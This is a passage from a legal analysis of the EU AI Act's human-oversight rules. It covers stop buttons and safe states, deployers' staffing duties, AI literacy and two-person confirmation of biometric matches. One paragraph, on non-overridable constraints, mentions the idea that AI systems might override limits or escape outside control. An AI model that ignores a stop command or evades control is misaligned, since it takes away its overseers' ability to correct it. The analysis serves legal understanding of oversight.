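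The reference to performance caused a bigger problem because a stopped system does not perform at all. On a literal reading, every stop would harm performance, and the exception would cancel the rule. Parliament tied the exception to the "generally acknowledged state-of-the-art", perhaps so that providers would have to compare their systems with good current practice, but it did not explain how such a comparison would work.

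It was also unclear when the exception would apply. Paragraph 4 governs how the provider supplies the system, which suggests that a provider could have relied on the exception during design and left out the stop button. Alternatively, the provider could have fitted a button that worked only when the system calculated that stopping was safe, so an overseer might have been unable to stop a system whose calculations were wrong.

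### A patient under anaesthetic

Gassner uses an example from an operating theatre to show what the different wordings would have meant. An AI system displays a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a fixed limit, and predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure five minutes ahead. Forty minutes into the operation, the prediction software develops a fault and gives a false warning every 20 seconds. The anaesthetist can disregard each warning under point (d), but the noise makes it easy to miss a real alarm, so they want to stop the system.

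Under the Commission's and the Council's wording, a switch that turned off the predictions, the alarms and the display together would have satisfied the text of point (e). If the patient's oxygen had fallen a minute later, the system would not have warned anyone. Point (e) did not require anything better, although a careful provider would have built it and the Act's risk management rules would have pushed the provider to do so.

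Under Parliament's wording, the provider would have had to make sure the system halted safely. Pressing the button might end the predictions but leave the readings on the screen and the fixed alarms working. However, the provider could have tried to rely on the exception and supply no button.

The provider might even have had figures to support this. Suppose that in 10,000 operations, staff needlessly switch the whole system off 200 times, and four patients are harmed because nobody notices their condition getting worse. In the same operations, the system fails badly five times, and switching it off prevents harm to three patients. The provider could truthfully report that human interference increases the risks on average, although three other patients would have been harmed without the button.

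Under the final Act, the provider has no such exception and must look for a way to make stopping safer. If the fixed alarms keep working after someone presses the button, staff might be warned in time for three of the four patients. Pressing the button would then harm one person and save three. A safe halt can therefore remove much of the harm that Parliament's exception was meant to prevent, without taking control from the anaesthetist.

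The solution is less simple if the system also controls the pump that keeps the patient unconscious. The patient may wake up if the pump stops, and may receive too much of the drug if it continues at its last rate. One possible safe state is to hold that rate briefly, sound an alarm and hand control to the anaesthetist. This is safe only while someone is there to take over. The provider would have to tell the hospital to ensure that someone is, as one of the measures that paragraph 3 leaves to the deployer.

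### For and against the dropped exception

Griesel and Matschak call the removal of the exception "not understandable", at least in view of the medical examples. Their criticism is strongest where the danger comes from intervening rather than stopping. If a surgeon grabs a robotic arm mid-cut to correct its path, the movement may do more damage than the error. The safe-state condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to stopping.

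An explicit exception would also have given providers more certainty. A manufacturer that leaves out a dangerous control would rather cite a rule that permits the omission than defend its judgement after an accident.

The main argument against the exception is that providers would have decided whether it applied to their own products. Evidence that people make things worse is easy to find. Studies of automation bias show people accepting wrong outputs, and a general warning can lead them to reject correct ones. Lawmakers can use such findings to demand better oversight, but under Parliament's wording a provider could have used them to justify removing the overseer's controls.

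A system's average performance is also a poor guide to whether it needs a stop button. A system that outperforms anaesthetists in 9,995 of 10,000 operations can still need one for the other five. The button is mainly useful in rare situations that the provider did not foresee, and the provider's test results contain little information about those.

The reference to performance would have allowed arguments unrelated to safety. The provider of a recruitment tool could have claimed that interruptions slow down hiring or make the rankings less consistent. A narrower exception, limited to stated situations in which stopping endangers people and subject to outside review, would have been easier to defend. The negotiators instead removed the whole exception, and their reasons do not appear in any published record.

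### Whether "appropriate and proportionate" fills the gap

The negotiators may have thought the exception redundant, because paragraph 4 requires each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate". This is an inference, but the phrase can cover some of the same cases. If a component cannot be stopped safely, its provider can argue that a stop button would be inappropriate and offer another form of control, such as a switch to manual operation.

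The word "or" in point (e) may also help. Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation *or* interrupt it. A provider could read this as a choice between two designs, but it could equally mean that the overseer should have both options. The second reading fits the point's purpose better, because the overseer is the one who faces the emergency.

The phrase is still narrower than the exception in one respect, because what is appropriate depends on the purpose of oversight. Under paragraph 2, that purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and performance is not included. A drop in performance matters if it puts a patient in danger, but if the button would only slow down a recruitment process, a provider cannot easily use that to justify leaving it out.

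The phrase also fits adjusting a control better than removing it. A provider could restrict the button to trained staff, require a second press to confirm, or delay the halt by a few seconds while the system reaches a safe position, and the overseer would still be able to stop the system.

Parliament's text makes it harder to treat "appropriate and proportionate" as a full substitute for the exception, because amendment 317 put that phrase at the head of the same list to which Parliament added the exception. Either Parliament thought the exception achieved something more, or its members drafted the two amendments without comparing them. A provider that now claims the same freedom under the opening words of paragraph 4 will face the objection that lawmakers considered an express exception and did not adopt it. The objection has some weight, but it would have more if the negotiators had explained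 why they dropped the exception.

### Limits that the system cannot override

A stop button is useful only if the system responds to it. The Commission addressed this in recital 48 of its draft, under which oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system is subject to built-in operational constraints that it cannot override and is "responsive to the human operator". The passage was still in recital 48 of the provisional agreement after the trilogue, and it is now in recital 73 of the final Act with essentially the same wording.

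The recital combines two safeguards, built-in constraints and responsiveness to the human operator. A built-in constraint works even when nobody is watching. For example, a drug pump might have a maximum rate that its AI component cannot change, whatever dose it calculates. Responsiveness matters when a person steps in. If the anaesthetist presses "stop", the command should take effect even if the AI component has calculated that the pump should continue.

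A provider can achieve this by keeping the stop function separate from the AI component. If the button sends a request to the software that has gone wrong, that software may not respond, or may respond too late. A separate circuit or program can cut the component off even then. Parliament's exception would have fitted badly with this principle if providers had implemented it as a button that the system could override.

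The recital restricts only what the system can override. It leaves open whether people may change a limit, and there are good reasons to let some people do so. For example, a doctor may need to exceed the pump's usual maximum for a very heavy patient. The provider could allow this with a password or a second doctor's approval and still prevent the AI component from exceeding the maximum on its own.

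Griesel and Matschak connect the recital with the idea that some AI systems try to escape outside control to keep operating. They cite *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, in support. That article is a theoretical argument about the limits of controlling a hypothetical superintelligent machine, so it is weak evidence about the products the Act covers. The recital makes sense without that idea, because an ordinary software error can cause a poorly designed program to exceed a limit or ignore a command.

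Article 14 itself contains no such rule on constraints. The closest provision, paragraph 3(a), covers measures that the provider builds into the system when technically feasible. A provider therefore does not break the law simply by omitting a fixed limit. But if its system can ignore the stop button, an authority could use the recital to argue that overseers cannot really interrupt the system.

The final recital also calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, that help the overseer to decide whether and when to intervene, or to stop the system if it does not perform as intended. In the operating theatre, a message that the prediction software has lost contact with a sensor would be far more informative to the anaesthetist than another alarm.

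### Stopping in official guidance and draft standards

The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 address which systems count as high-risk. The Commission planned further guidelines on compliance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

National guidance is more specific. AESIA tells providers that a system, however autonomous, must have a mechanism for "immediate deactivation". The organisation using it may also have a business continuity plan so that the work the system supports can resume. Providers should explain in their manuals how to interrupt the system, and the system should record both the action it proposed and the action a person finally took.

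AESIA added the word "immediate", which is hard to reconcile with the safe-state wording that the guide quotes but does not explain. A drug pump, for example, may need several seconds to hand over control safely. A continuity plan doesn't fully solve this problem, because it covers how an organisation restores its service, while a patient may need protection in the first seconds after the halt.

AESIA's insulin pump avoids the worst of the problem because a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient uses the pump. If someone deactivates the AI, the doctor can set the dose without it. A pump that adjusted the dose by itself overnight would need a fallback that worked while the patient and the doctor slept.

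The European standards bodies are working on more detailed rules. In December 2025, AESIA listed human oversight, logging and transparency as the three subjects of a single draft standard. By August 2026, human oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, includes the draft's contents list. DIN opened the draft to public comment until 7 October 2026.

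The draft has separate clauses on "disregard", "override" and "reverse", and a fourth on "safe state transition", so its structure follows the distinction between points (d) and (e) more closely than AESIA's guide does. The word "transition" is apt because the danger often arises on the way to the safe state, for example when control of the drug pump passes to the anaesthetist.

The scope in *AI trustworthiness framework*, published by the British standards body BSI, describes the draft standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The standard isn't specific to any sector, so the makers of an anaesthesia monitor and of a recruitment tool would both use it, and each would still have to establish what a safe state means for its own product.

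Two other clauses cover subjects close to Parliament's exception. One deals with the time available to react, and the other is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". DIN lists both under risk management, with clauses on identifying risk scenarios and on selecting and documenting measures. Their placement there suggests that a provider whose system acts too fast for a person to intervene would have to examine the risk and choose other safeguards. Under Parliament's exception, the provider might instead have been able to leave out the stop function.

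## What the deployer must do

A stop button only helps if someone is watching the system and knows when to press it. Article 14 binds the provider, so it cannot ensure that a hospital using the system assigns such a person. The deployer's duties are in Article 26 of the final Act, which was Article 29 in the drafts. The Commission's proposal left staffing almost entirely to the deployer. Under the final Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but they can still decide how many people to assign and how much time to give them.

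### The gap in the Commission's draft

In the Commission's draft, the provider chose the oversight measures and described them in the instructions for use. Article 29(1) required users to follow those instructions, while Article 29(2) preserved the user's "discretion in organising its own resources and activities" when carrying out the measures. Users also had to monitor the system as the instructions described, and suspend it if they had reason to think it posed a risk. No article required them to assign someone to oversee the system.

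The technology law scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, called this "somewhat strange". They pointed out that a provider willing to take regulatory risks might not ask for rigorous oversight in its instructions, and that a user who followed them would not be liable. If the vendor of a recruitment tool wrote "review the rankings as you see fit", an employer could comply without reviewing any. They saw some use in the duty to follow instructions, because people harmed by a system might be able to invoke that duty when suing under national law. But it would help a rejected applicant only if the vendor had asked for a check and the employer had skipped it.

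The Commission had earlier considered a stricter rule. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare the proposal with a January 2021 draft that later leaked. That draft also required providers to specify organisational measures and users to follow them, so that overseers could decide against using the system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". By April the Commission had dropped this rule and given users discretion instead. The proposal mentioned the overseer's "competence, training and authority" only in recital 48, which imposed no duty.

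The leaked wording dealt with a problem that better design cannot fix. A recruiter who is able to overrule the tool may still avoid doing so if their manager treats every override as a mistake. The Commission did not explain why it changed the wording. One possible defence is that users range from two-person clinics to ministries, and that many already had to follow other rules on staffing and professional competence, which the draft left in force. This defence is stronger for hospitals, whose nurses need a licence to practise, than for employers, who can reject job applicants without one.

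### What governments said in 2021

In comments that the Council of the European Union circulated in November 2021, Denmark wrote that providers would find it difficult to design measures that let an overseer fully understand a system, and that this also depended on the overseer's competences. That is a good argument for giving the provider and the user separate duties, because the provider controls the information and the user chooses the person who receives it. But Denmark did not comment on the first four paragraphs of Article 29, where a duty to choose a competent person would have belonged.

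In comments in another Council of the European Union paper, Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier was responsible for reducing risk. It also asked whether the parties could settle this by contract, with the danger that the user would end up with all the responsibilities. Belgium was writing about liability for damage, not specifically about Article 14, but oversight has the same problem. A large vendor could write into its instructions that the customer must check every output, knowing that no customer has the staff to do so. The vendor would then have an oversight measure on paper, and the customer would take the blame when it failed.

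The European Parliament later proposed a partial remedy in amendment 398. It would have made unfair contract terms, including those that passed on fines under the Act, non-binding when a company imposed them on a small business or start-up. But the amendment covered contracts for tools, components and services that go into high-risk systems, so it would have done little for a hospital buying a finished product. The final Act does not contain it.

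### How France divided the duties

Portugal suggested that users identify some oversight measures themselves, which would have put a user duty inside Article 14. France instead separated the provider's duties from the user's. In the Commission's version of paragraph 4, the oversight "measures" had to enable the overseer to do things such as interpret an output, and the user had to carry out some of those measures. If the overseer could not interpret an output, the provider and the user could each blame the other's measures.

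The January 2022 draft instead required the system to be supplied to the user in a way that lets overseers do what the list describes. Only the provider supplies the system, so this wording clearly gave the technical duty to the provider, as the Council of the European Union said it intended in its covering note. France deferred some of the comments about users to Article 29. From then on, Article 14 dealt with what a person could do with the system, while the question of who that person was fell under Article 29.

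France also replaced "individuals" with "natural persons". Griesel and Matschak explain that the Commission's wording was ambiguous, at least in German, because *Personen* can include companies and the user could itself be a company. Parliament took the clearer wording from the Council, along with the rest of the opening of paragraph 4, though Griesel and Matschak credit the change to the trilogue agreement, which they describe as building on Parliament's proposal.

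### The Council's duty to assign competent people

The Council filled part of the gap with a new Article 29(1a), which required users to assign human oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Council took this wording from recital 48 of the Commission's proposal and made it binding.

The Council's text required an overseer to have all three of competence, training and authority. A senior recruiter may have the competence to judge applicants and the authority to overrule a ranking, but no training on the tool that produced it. An intern may have had the training but lack the authority to invite a candidate whom the tool rejected. Choosing either as overseer would have breached the Council's text, but not the Commission's draft.

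The Council also rewrote Article 29(4) to require users to implement human oversight as well as monitor the system, in both cases on the basis of the instructions. This made it harder to claim that oversight was solely the provider's concern. But the amount of oversight still depended on the instructions, so a user could assign a highly competent person and still provide little oversight if the provider's instructions required little. The user also kept its discretion over resources.

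### Parliament's version

Parliament explained in a new recital, 58a, why it was putting more duties on deployers. It argued that risks come from how people use a system as well as from its design, and that deployers are best placed to understand how the system is actually used. They know the setting and the people the system is likely to affect, including vulnerable groups, so they can spot risks that the provider did not foresee. Parliament therefore wanted them to choose suitable arrangements for oversight and complaints.

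The argument is sound but incomplete. A vendor may have tested its recruitment tool on 50,000 applications without knowing that one customer hires mostly people returning from long career breaks, and that customer may not know that the tool penalises such breaks. The recital supports requiring the deployer to staff oversight properly, but it does not justify asking less of the provider.

In amendment 401, the European Parliament required deployers to implement human oversight and to ensure that overseers were "competent, properly qualified and trained" and had the resources to supervise effectively. The resources requirement made this text broader than the Council's version, because an overseer who is competent, trained and authorised can still have too much work to supervise well.

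Parliament then weakened the duty by applying it only "to the extent deployers exercise control" over the system. It may have borrowed the phrase from the Commission's Article 29(3), which required users to ensure that input data was relevant, to the extent that they controlled the data. The condition makes less sense for staffing than for data, since an employer cannot be responsible for data it never handles. An employer that rents software running on the vendor's servers has little control over the system but still decides who reads the rankings, so under amendment 401 it could have argued that it owed little oversight.

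Parliament put a second set of staffing rules in Article 14 itself. Amendment 314 required overseers to have sufficient AI literacy and "the necessary support and authority", but did not specify who had to ensure this. Article 14 is one of the requirements that providers must meet, so on one reading a software company would have been responsible for the authority that its customers gave their own employees. Amendment 334, on making overseers aware of bias, had the same problem. Amendment 401 was a better place for such rules because it was addressed to the deployer.

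### From "user" to "deployer"

Parliament also replaced "user", the Commission's word for organisations that run AI systems, with "deployer". Griesel and Matschak, citing Daniel Becker and Daniel Feuerstack, report that Parliament chose the new term to distinguish these organisations more clearly from private internet users. The substance of the definition stayed the same.

Griesel and Matschak noticed that Article 14(3)(b), on measures for the deployer to carry out, still used the old term "user" in Parliament's text and in the trilogue agreement. They could not tell whether this was an editorial error or whether Parliament wanted the user to remain a separate addressee, but they thought the word should be read as "deployer".

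Parliament's other amendments suggest that it kept "user" by mistake, since it changed the word in Articles 28 and 29 but not in Articles 13 and 14. It also used "user" in passages it rewrote, such as the opening of paragraph 4 and the rule on biometric matches, so it had not simply overlooked an old clause. If it copied the Council's wording for paragraph 4, it would have copied the old term too, since the Council's covering note refers to "users". Griesel and Matschak are therefore mistaken to attribute "deployer" to the Council's mandate as well.

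The slip could have caused confusion because, without a definition, the "user" of a hospital system might have been either the hospital that bought it or the nurse who looked at the screen. Only the hospital can schedule staff or pay for training. The final Article 14 refers to the deployer throughout.

### The final Article 26

Article 26(2) of the final Act keeps the Council's verb, "assign", and its three requirements. The negotiators added "the necessary support", probably by moving it from the provider's article, where Parliament's amendment 314 had put it. They dropped the condition about control, so an employer that rents its software has the same staffing duty as one that runs the software on its own computers.

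The negotiators also dropped Parliament's reference to resources. The Act's term "support" is vaguer and could mean a colleague to consult, technical help, enough time, or a manager who backs a justified override. The last meaning would restore some of the protection in the leaked draft, but the Act does not define the word and the negotiators did not explain it.

Both mandates expressly required the deployer to implement human oversight, but the final text drops that phrase too. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. The omission probably makes little practical difference, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions, including those on oversight. However, the final text keeps a weakness that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius identified in 2021, which is that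 a deployer can meet most of its duties by following instructions that ask for too little.

Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures. The final text replaced the Commission's word "discretion" with "freedom", with no obvious change in meaning. This freedom does not override paragraph 2, so the deployer may choose its overseer only from people who have training. It is harder to establish whether a deployer has assigned enough overseers or given them a manageable workload, because an authority has no figure with which to contradict a deployer that says it has provided the necessary support.

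A company that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Each member state decides whether public bodies can be fined, and how much, so a public hospital may face a smaller fine than a private one, or none.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, and must then meet Article 14 itself. For example, an employer that retrains a recruitment tool to assess staff for dismissal would have to work out what its overseers need to know and build in a way to stop the tool.

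Denmark warned in 2021 that providers might define a product's intended use very narrowly to avoid liability for any other use. Many users would then become providers by accident, and small companies could rarely afford the new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Denmark feared that this would discourage them from using AI at all.

The 2026 amendments make the change easier to manage but do not prevent it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one. Where relevant, this includes passing on technical documentation, giving access for testing and disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". The new provider needs this information to prepare its overseers. But the original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk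 one.

### AI literacy and its 2026 amendment

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Parliament introduced the idea in a new Article 4b and referred to it in its amendments to Articles 13 and 14. The negotiators removed those references but kept a general rule, which became Article 4. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers every AI system, including an office chatbot.

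Griesel and Matschak see the literacy rule as a modified form of amendment 334. That is doubtful as an account of the drafting, because Parliament's text contained both. But they are right that the literacy rule has a more sensible limit. It covers a provider's own staff and people acting on its behalf, so the provider does not have to educate its customers' employees.

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (Springlex, *Article 4 AI literacy*). In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty. The Commission and the member states would only have encouraged companies to train their staff.

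The European Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies to take steps to help improve AI literacy. According to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, it adopted amendments to that effect by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The law that followed is close to that position. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee a specific level for any individual.

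The European Union justified the change in recital 8 of the amending law by saying that strict obligations did not suit every type of company and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones. The recital mentions data on that burden but gives no figures. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

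The old rule required only a best effort, but it set a target for that effort. Suppose an employer shows its recruiters a 20-minute video and then finds that half of them still mistake a rank for a probability. It would have been hard to argue under the old wording that the video was enough, but the employer has a much better case under the new wording. The original article also applied to users such as a florist who writes advertisements with a chatbot, for whom a softer rule is reasonable.

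The change does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems. The amending law leaves Article 26 untouched, and the sentence about not guaranteeing a level of AI literacy refers only to the obligation in Article 4. Recital 91 of the Act still treats an adequate level of AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence. Companies must already comply with Article 4, while Article 26 applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

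### A hospital buys a triage system

Suppose a public hospital buys a new AI system in 2029 that sorts emergency patients into five levels of urgency, from 1 (immediate) to 5. It uses their age, symptoms, heart rate and blood pressure. The final Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The Commission's draft did not list it, although such a system could have qualified as a medical device. In the table, the system is assumed to be high-risk under every version of the text.

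| Text | What the provider owes | What the hospital owes |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | Oversight measures that enable staff to understand, correct and stop the system, described in the instructions | Follow the instructions and monitor the system; otherwise organise staff as it sees fit |
| Council's text | A system supplied in a state that enables staff to oversee it, with the measures described in the instructions | The same, and implement oversight through people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
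| Parliament's text | As in the Council's text, and make overseers aware of automation and confirmation bias | To the extent that it controls the system, implement oversight through competent, qualified and trained people with the necessary resources; ensure sufficient AI literacy |
| Final Act, as amended in 2026 | As in the Council's text | Take measures to follow the instructions; assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; support staff's AI literacy |

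The system relies heavily on heart rate, and some heart medicines keep the rate low even when a patient is losing blood. The provider knows this from its tests. Every version of the Act requires the provider to tell the hospital this, and the provider could also make the system prompt staff for the patient's medicines before it assigns a level. If the provider does neither, even the best nurse may not know why the system is unreliable for these patients.

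Suppose the provider has done its part by writing instructions that explain the weakness and require a nurse to confirm each level. A 70-year-old man who takes such a medicine arrives with internal bleeding. The system puts him at level 4, and an agency nurse who has never used the system confirms it. The hospital could say under the Commission's draft that a nurse had confirmed the level as instructed, but it has breached its duty under the Council's text and the final Act because the nurse had no training on the system.

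The nurse lacks authority if she or he is trained and suspects bleeding, but hospital rules allow only a senior doctor to change a level and that doctor is in surgery. If the nurse is trained and authorised but alone with 30 waiting patients and nobody to call, the hospital would probably satisfy the Council's three requirements. The patient's lawyer would then have to rely on the word "support" in the final Act, or on "resources" if Parliament's text had become law.

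The hospital has two further duties related to oversight. Under Article 27, as a public body, it must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how it will implement human oversight. It must notify the authority of the results, so its staffing plan will be in writing before anything goes wrong. If the hospital later has reason to think that the system endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. Nurses would then have to sort patients without the system, which they can do safely only if they have kept in practice.

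### What no text settles

Griesel and Matschak point out that the rules leave open how many qualified people a deployer must assign and whether it may assign third parties. The rules also leave open how much time these people must spend on oversight.

The Act sets the number of people required only for checking biometric matches. An emergency department that never closes needs at least one overseer on every shift and someone to take over during breaks. Either one nurse per triage desk or one nurse for four desks could be lawful, depending on how busy the desks are and what the provider has specified.

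The time available for each check matters at least as much. If the department sees 200 patients a day and a nurse spends three minutes checking each level, oversight takes ten hours of work a day. At 15 seconds each, it takes 50 minutes. A provider could set a minimum time in its instructions, and the hospital would then have to follow it. But requiring ten hours of work a day would make the product look expensive next to a competitor's that requires 50 minutes, so the provider has a commercial reason to leave the minimum out.

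The wording suggests that a deployer may outsource oversight. Article 26(2) refers to natural persons, not employees, and Article 4 covers people who work with a system on the deployer's behalf. A small hospital might get better oversight from a specialist company with trained nurses on call all night than from its own exhausted staff. However, a nurse in another city works from the same numbers as the system and may not see that the patient is pale and sweating. She also has authority only if the hospital has told its staff to act on her call. The hospital would still be the deployer and would have to show that she was competent, trained and supported.

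The outside company could be the provider, since Article 26 does not rule this out. The provider's staff would know the system's weaknesses better than anyone, but they would have a conflict of interest because they would be deciding, several times a night, whether to record a fault in their own employer's product.

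## Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before a deployer acts on it. The Commission proposed the rule in 2021. The Council tightened it by adding the word "separately", but later allowed EU or national law to exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Parliament added a standard for the people who do the checking. The final Act contains all three changes.

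### The danger of a false match

A face recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity passes a set threshold, the system reports a match. It can wrongly match two people because they look alike or because a picture is dark or blurred.

In recital 33 of its draft, the Commission warned that inaccurate remote identification could lead to biased results and discrimination, and said such systems therefore needed specific rules on logging and human oversight. Its recitals did not explain why two people had to check a match. The Council of the European Union gave a reason in December 2022 by adding a passage to recital 48 about the "significant consequences for persons in case of incorrect matches". That passage is now in recital 73 of the final Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

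False matches are common in large databases even when the software is accurate. Suppose a police force searches a database of 2 million photographs with software that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. Each search returns two innocent people on average, so 1,000 searches return about 2,000. If the real offender is in the database for 500 of those searches, and the software finds them every time, about four in five matches are still innocent people.

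The table shows what happens if people review these matches, assuming each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the innocent people and wrongly rejects 10% of the offenders.

| Review | Innocent people confirmed | Offenders confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 500 | 20% |
| One person | 200 | 450 | 69% |
| Two people, each judging alone | 20 | 405 | 95% |
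| Two people, the second copying the first | 200 | 450 | 69% |

Adding a second reviewer who judges independently spares 180 innocent people from being wrongly identified, but it also loses 45 correct identifications. These figures overstate the rule's benefit because they assume that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Both reviewers will probably misidentify an innocent man who closely resembles the offender. The second check is more useful against mistakes caused by haste or inattention.

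### The word "separately"

The Commission's draft required only that at least two natural persons had "verified and confirmed" the identification. Two officers could have complied by looking at the screen together, or the second could have signed below the first officer's name without looking. A second reviewer who copies the first adds nothing, as the last row of the table shows.

France inserted "separately" in its Presidency draft of January 2022. According to the accompanying Council of the European Union note, the word was meant to ensure effective oversight of biometric identification.

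An American case shows how a second opinion can fail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that June. Software had matched a poor still from the shop's security video with Williams's driving-licence photograph. The police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked out Williams, who then spent about 30 hours in custody. The line-up did not independently confirm the match, because the contractor was working from the same poor image and the software had already selected a man who resembled the thief.

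The word "separately" probably would not have prevented this. The final Act does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, or require either to consult other evidence. Two officers in different rooms could compare the same blurred still with the same photograph, and both could trust the software too much. A provider that wanted a stronger check could hide the first officer's conclusion from the second. It could also mix the suggested photograph with five similar faces without revealing which one the software chose.

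### Parliament's standard for verifiers

In amendment 320, the European Parliament required the two people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Council had already used this phrase in its article on users, where it applied to overseers in general. Repeating it in paragraph 5 was still useful, because a person who confirms a match need not be an assigned overseer. At night, for example, the second person might be whoever is at the front desk. Comparing the faces of strangers takes skill, and a junior officer also needs the authority to reject a match that a superior has accepted.

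| Text | How the two people verify | Standard for verifiers | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | "verified and confirmed" | None | None |
| French Presidency draft, January 2022 | "separately verified and confirmed" | None | None |
| Council's text | Same as the French draft | None in paragraph 5 | Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate |
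| Parliament's text | Same as the Commission's draft | Competence, training and authority | None |
| Final Act | Same as the French draft | Same as Parliament's text | Same as the Council's text |

Parliament may have deliberately rejected the exemption, since it copied the opening of paragraph 4 from the Council and could have copied the exemption too. But Parliament also left out "separately", which its members had no obvious reason to oppose, so they may have amended the Commission's version of paragraph 5 without looking at the Council's.

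### Which systems the rule covers

Paragraph 5 applies to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, so every change to that point also changed which systems the two-person rule covered.

The Commission listed "real-time" and "post" remote biometric identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that a real-time system captures and compares faces live, while a post system works on existing material, such as CCTV recordings. The Commission defined a system as remote if it identified people at a distance and its user did not know beforehand whether they would be present.

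In June 2022, France proposed defining biometric identification in a "functional" way, according to Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition*. The Council's text then replaced the test of what the user knew with a test of whether a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The final definition, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes, keeps the references to active involvement and distance.

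The new test is easier to apply because it depends on what happens to the person, not on what the police expected. A suspect who presses a finger onto a scanner at a police station is actively involved, so the scanner is outside the definition. A hidden camera in a doorway can fall within the definition even from one metre away, because the text says only "typically at a distance".

Parliament's amendment 711 instead deleted "remote", which would have extended the two-person rule to all biometric identification, including the fingerprint scanner. Amendment 712 excluded verification, which checks only whether a person is who they claim to be, as when an airport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport.

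Amendment 711 also excluded systems "mentioned in Article 5", the article on banned practices. Parliament's version of that article banned live remote identification in public spaces, but let police search recorded footage in cases of serious crime if a court had authorised it. Read literally, the exclusion also covered these permitted searches, which would have escaped both the high-risk requirements and the two-person rule. Parliament presumably meant to exclude only what it had banned.

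The final Annex III covers "remote biometric identification systems", as in the Council's text, and excludes verification, as Parliament wanted. Systems that infer emotions or sort people by sensitive characteristics are listed in separate points of the annex, so paragraph 5 does not apply to them.

The rule applies to private companies as well as public authorities. A supermarket that scans shoppers' faces for people it has banned would need two trained employees to confirm each match, assuming data protection law allowed the scanning at all.

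### Who may confirm a match

According to the recital, the two people may come "from one or more entities" and may include the person operating the system. A police force can therefore use two officers from the same unit. The officer who ran the search can be one of them, so the rule often requires only one additional person in practice.

Letting the officer who ran the search be one of the two people makes the rule easier for small forces to follow, but it also weakens the check. That officer chose the image and may have spent weeks on the case, and so has more reason than a stranger to see a likeness. A force can still ask for two people who have not worked on the case, or borrow the second from a neighbouring force.

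The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delays, and that it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. The two people do not have to write down their reasons.

Paragraph 5 is part of the provider's requirements, even though it restricts what the deployer does. The provider must choose oversight measures that "ensure" nobody acts on an unconfirmed match. The most reliable measure is probably to have the software withhold the person's name until two people have logged in and confirmed the match. A provider could also put the rule in its instructions, which deployers must follow, but those are easier to ignore than a restriction built into the software.

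An outside body may examine this choice. In recital 64, the Council described remote biometric identification as the only exception to the general rule that providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. Under Article 43 of the final Act, the provider needs an outside assessment unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements.

### What the logs record

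Article 12, on logging, requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5).

The Commission put this list in its draft, and it appears almost unchanged in Article 12(3) of the final Act. France and the Council rewrote other parts of Article 12 but not the list. Parliament changed the rest of the article in amendments 295 to 298, but also kept the list.

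The minimum log is weak evidence that the check was real. A defence lawyer could learn from it that officers A and B confirmed the match, but not that B did so four seconds after A. The log need not show whether a third officer had first looked at the photographs and disagreed. If officers share a log-in, one person could enter both confirmations. Personal log-ins and a time stamp for each decision would easily solve much of this, but the list does not expressly require them.

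Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If a defendant first hears of the match at a trial a year later, the police may already have deleted the logs, although rules on criminal evidence may require the police to keep them longer.

### How the exemption entered the text

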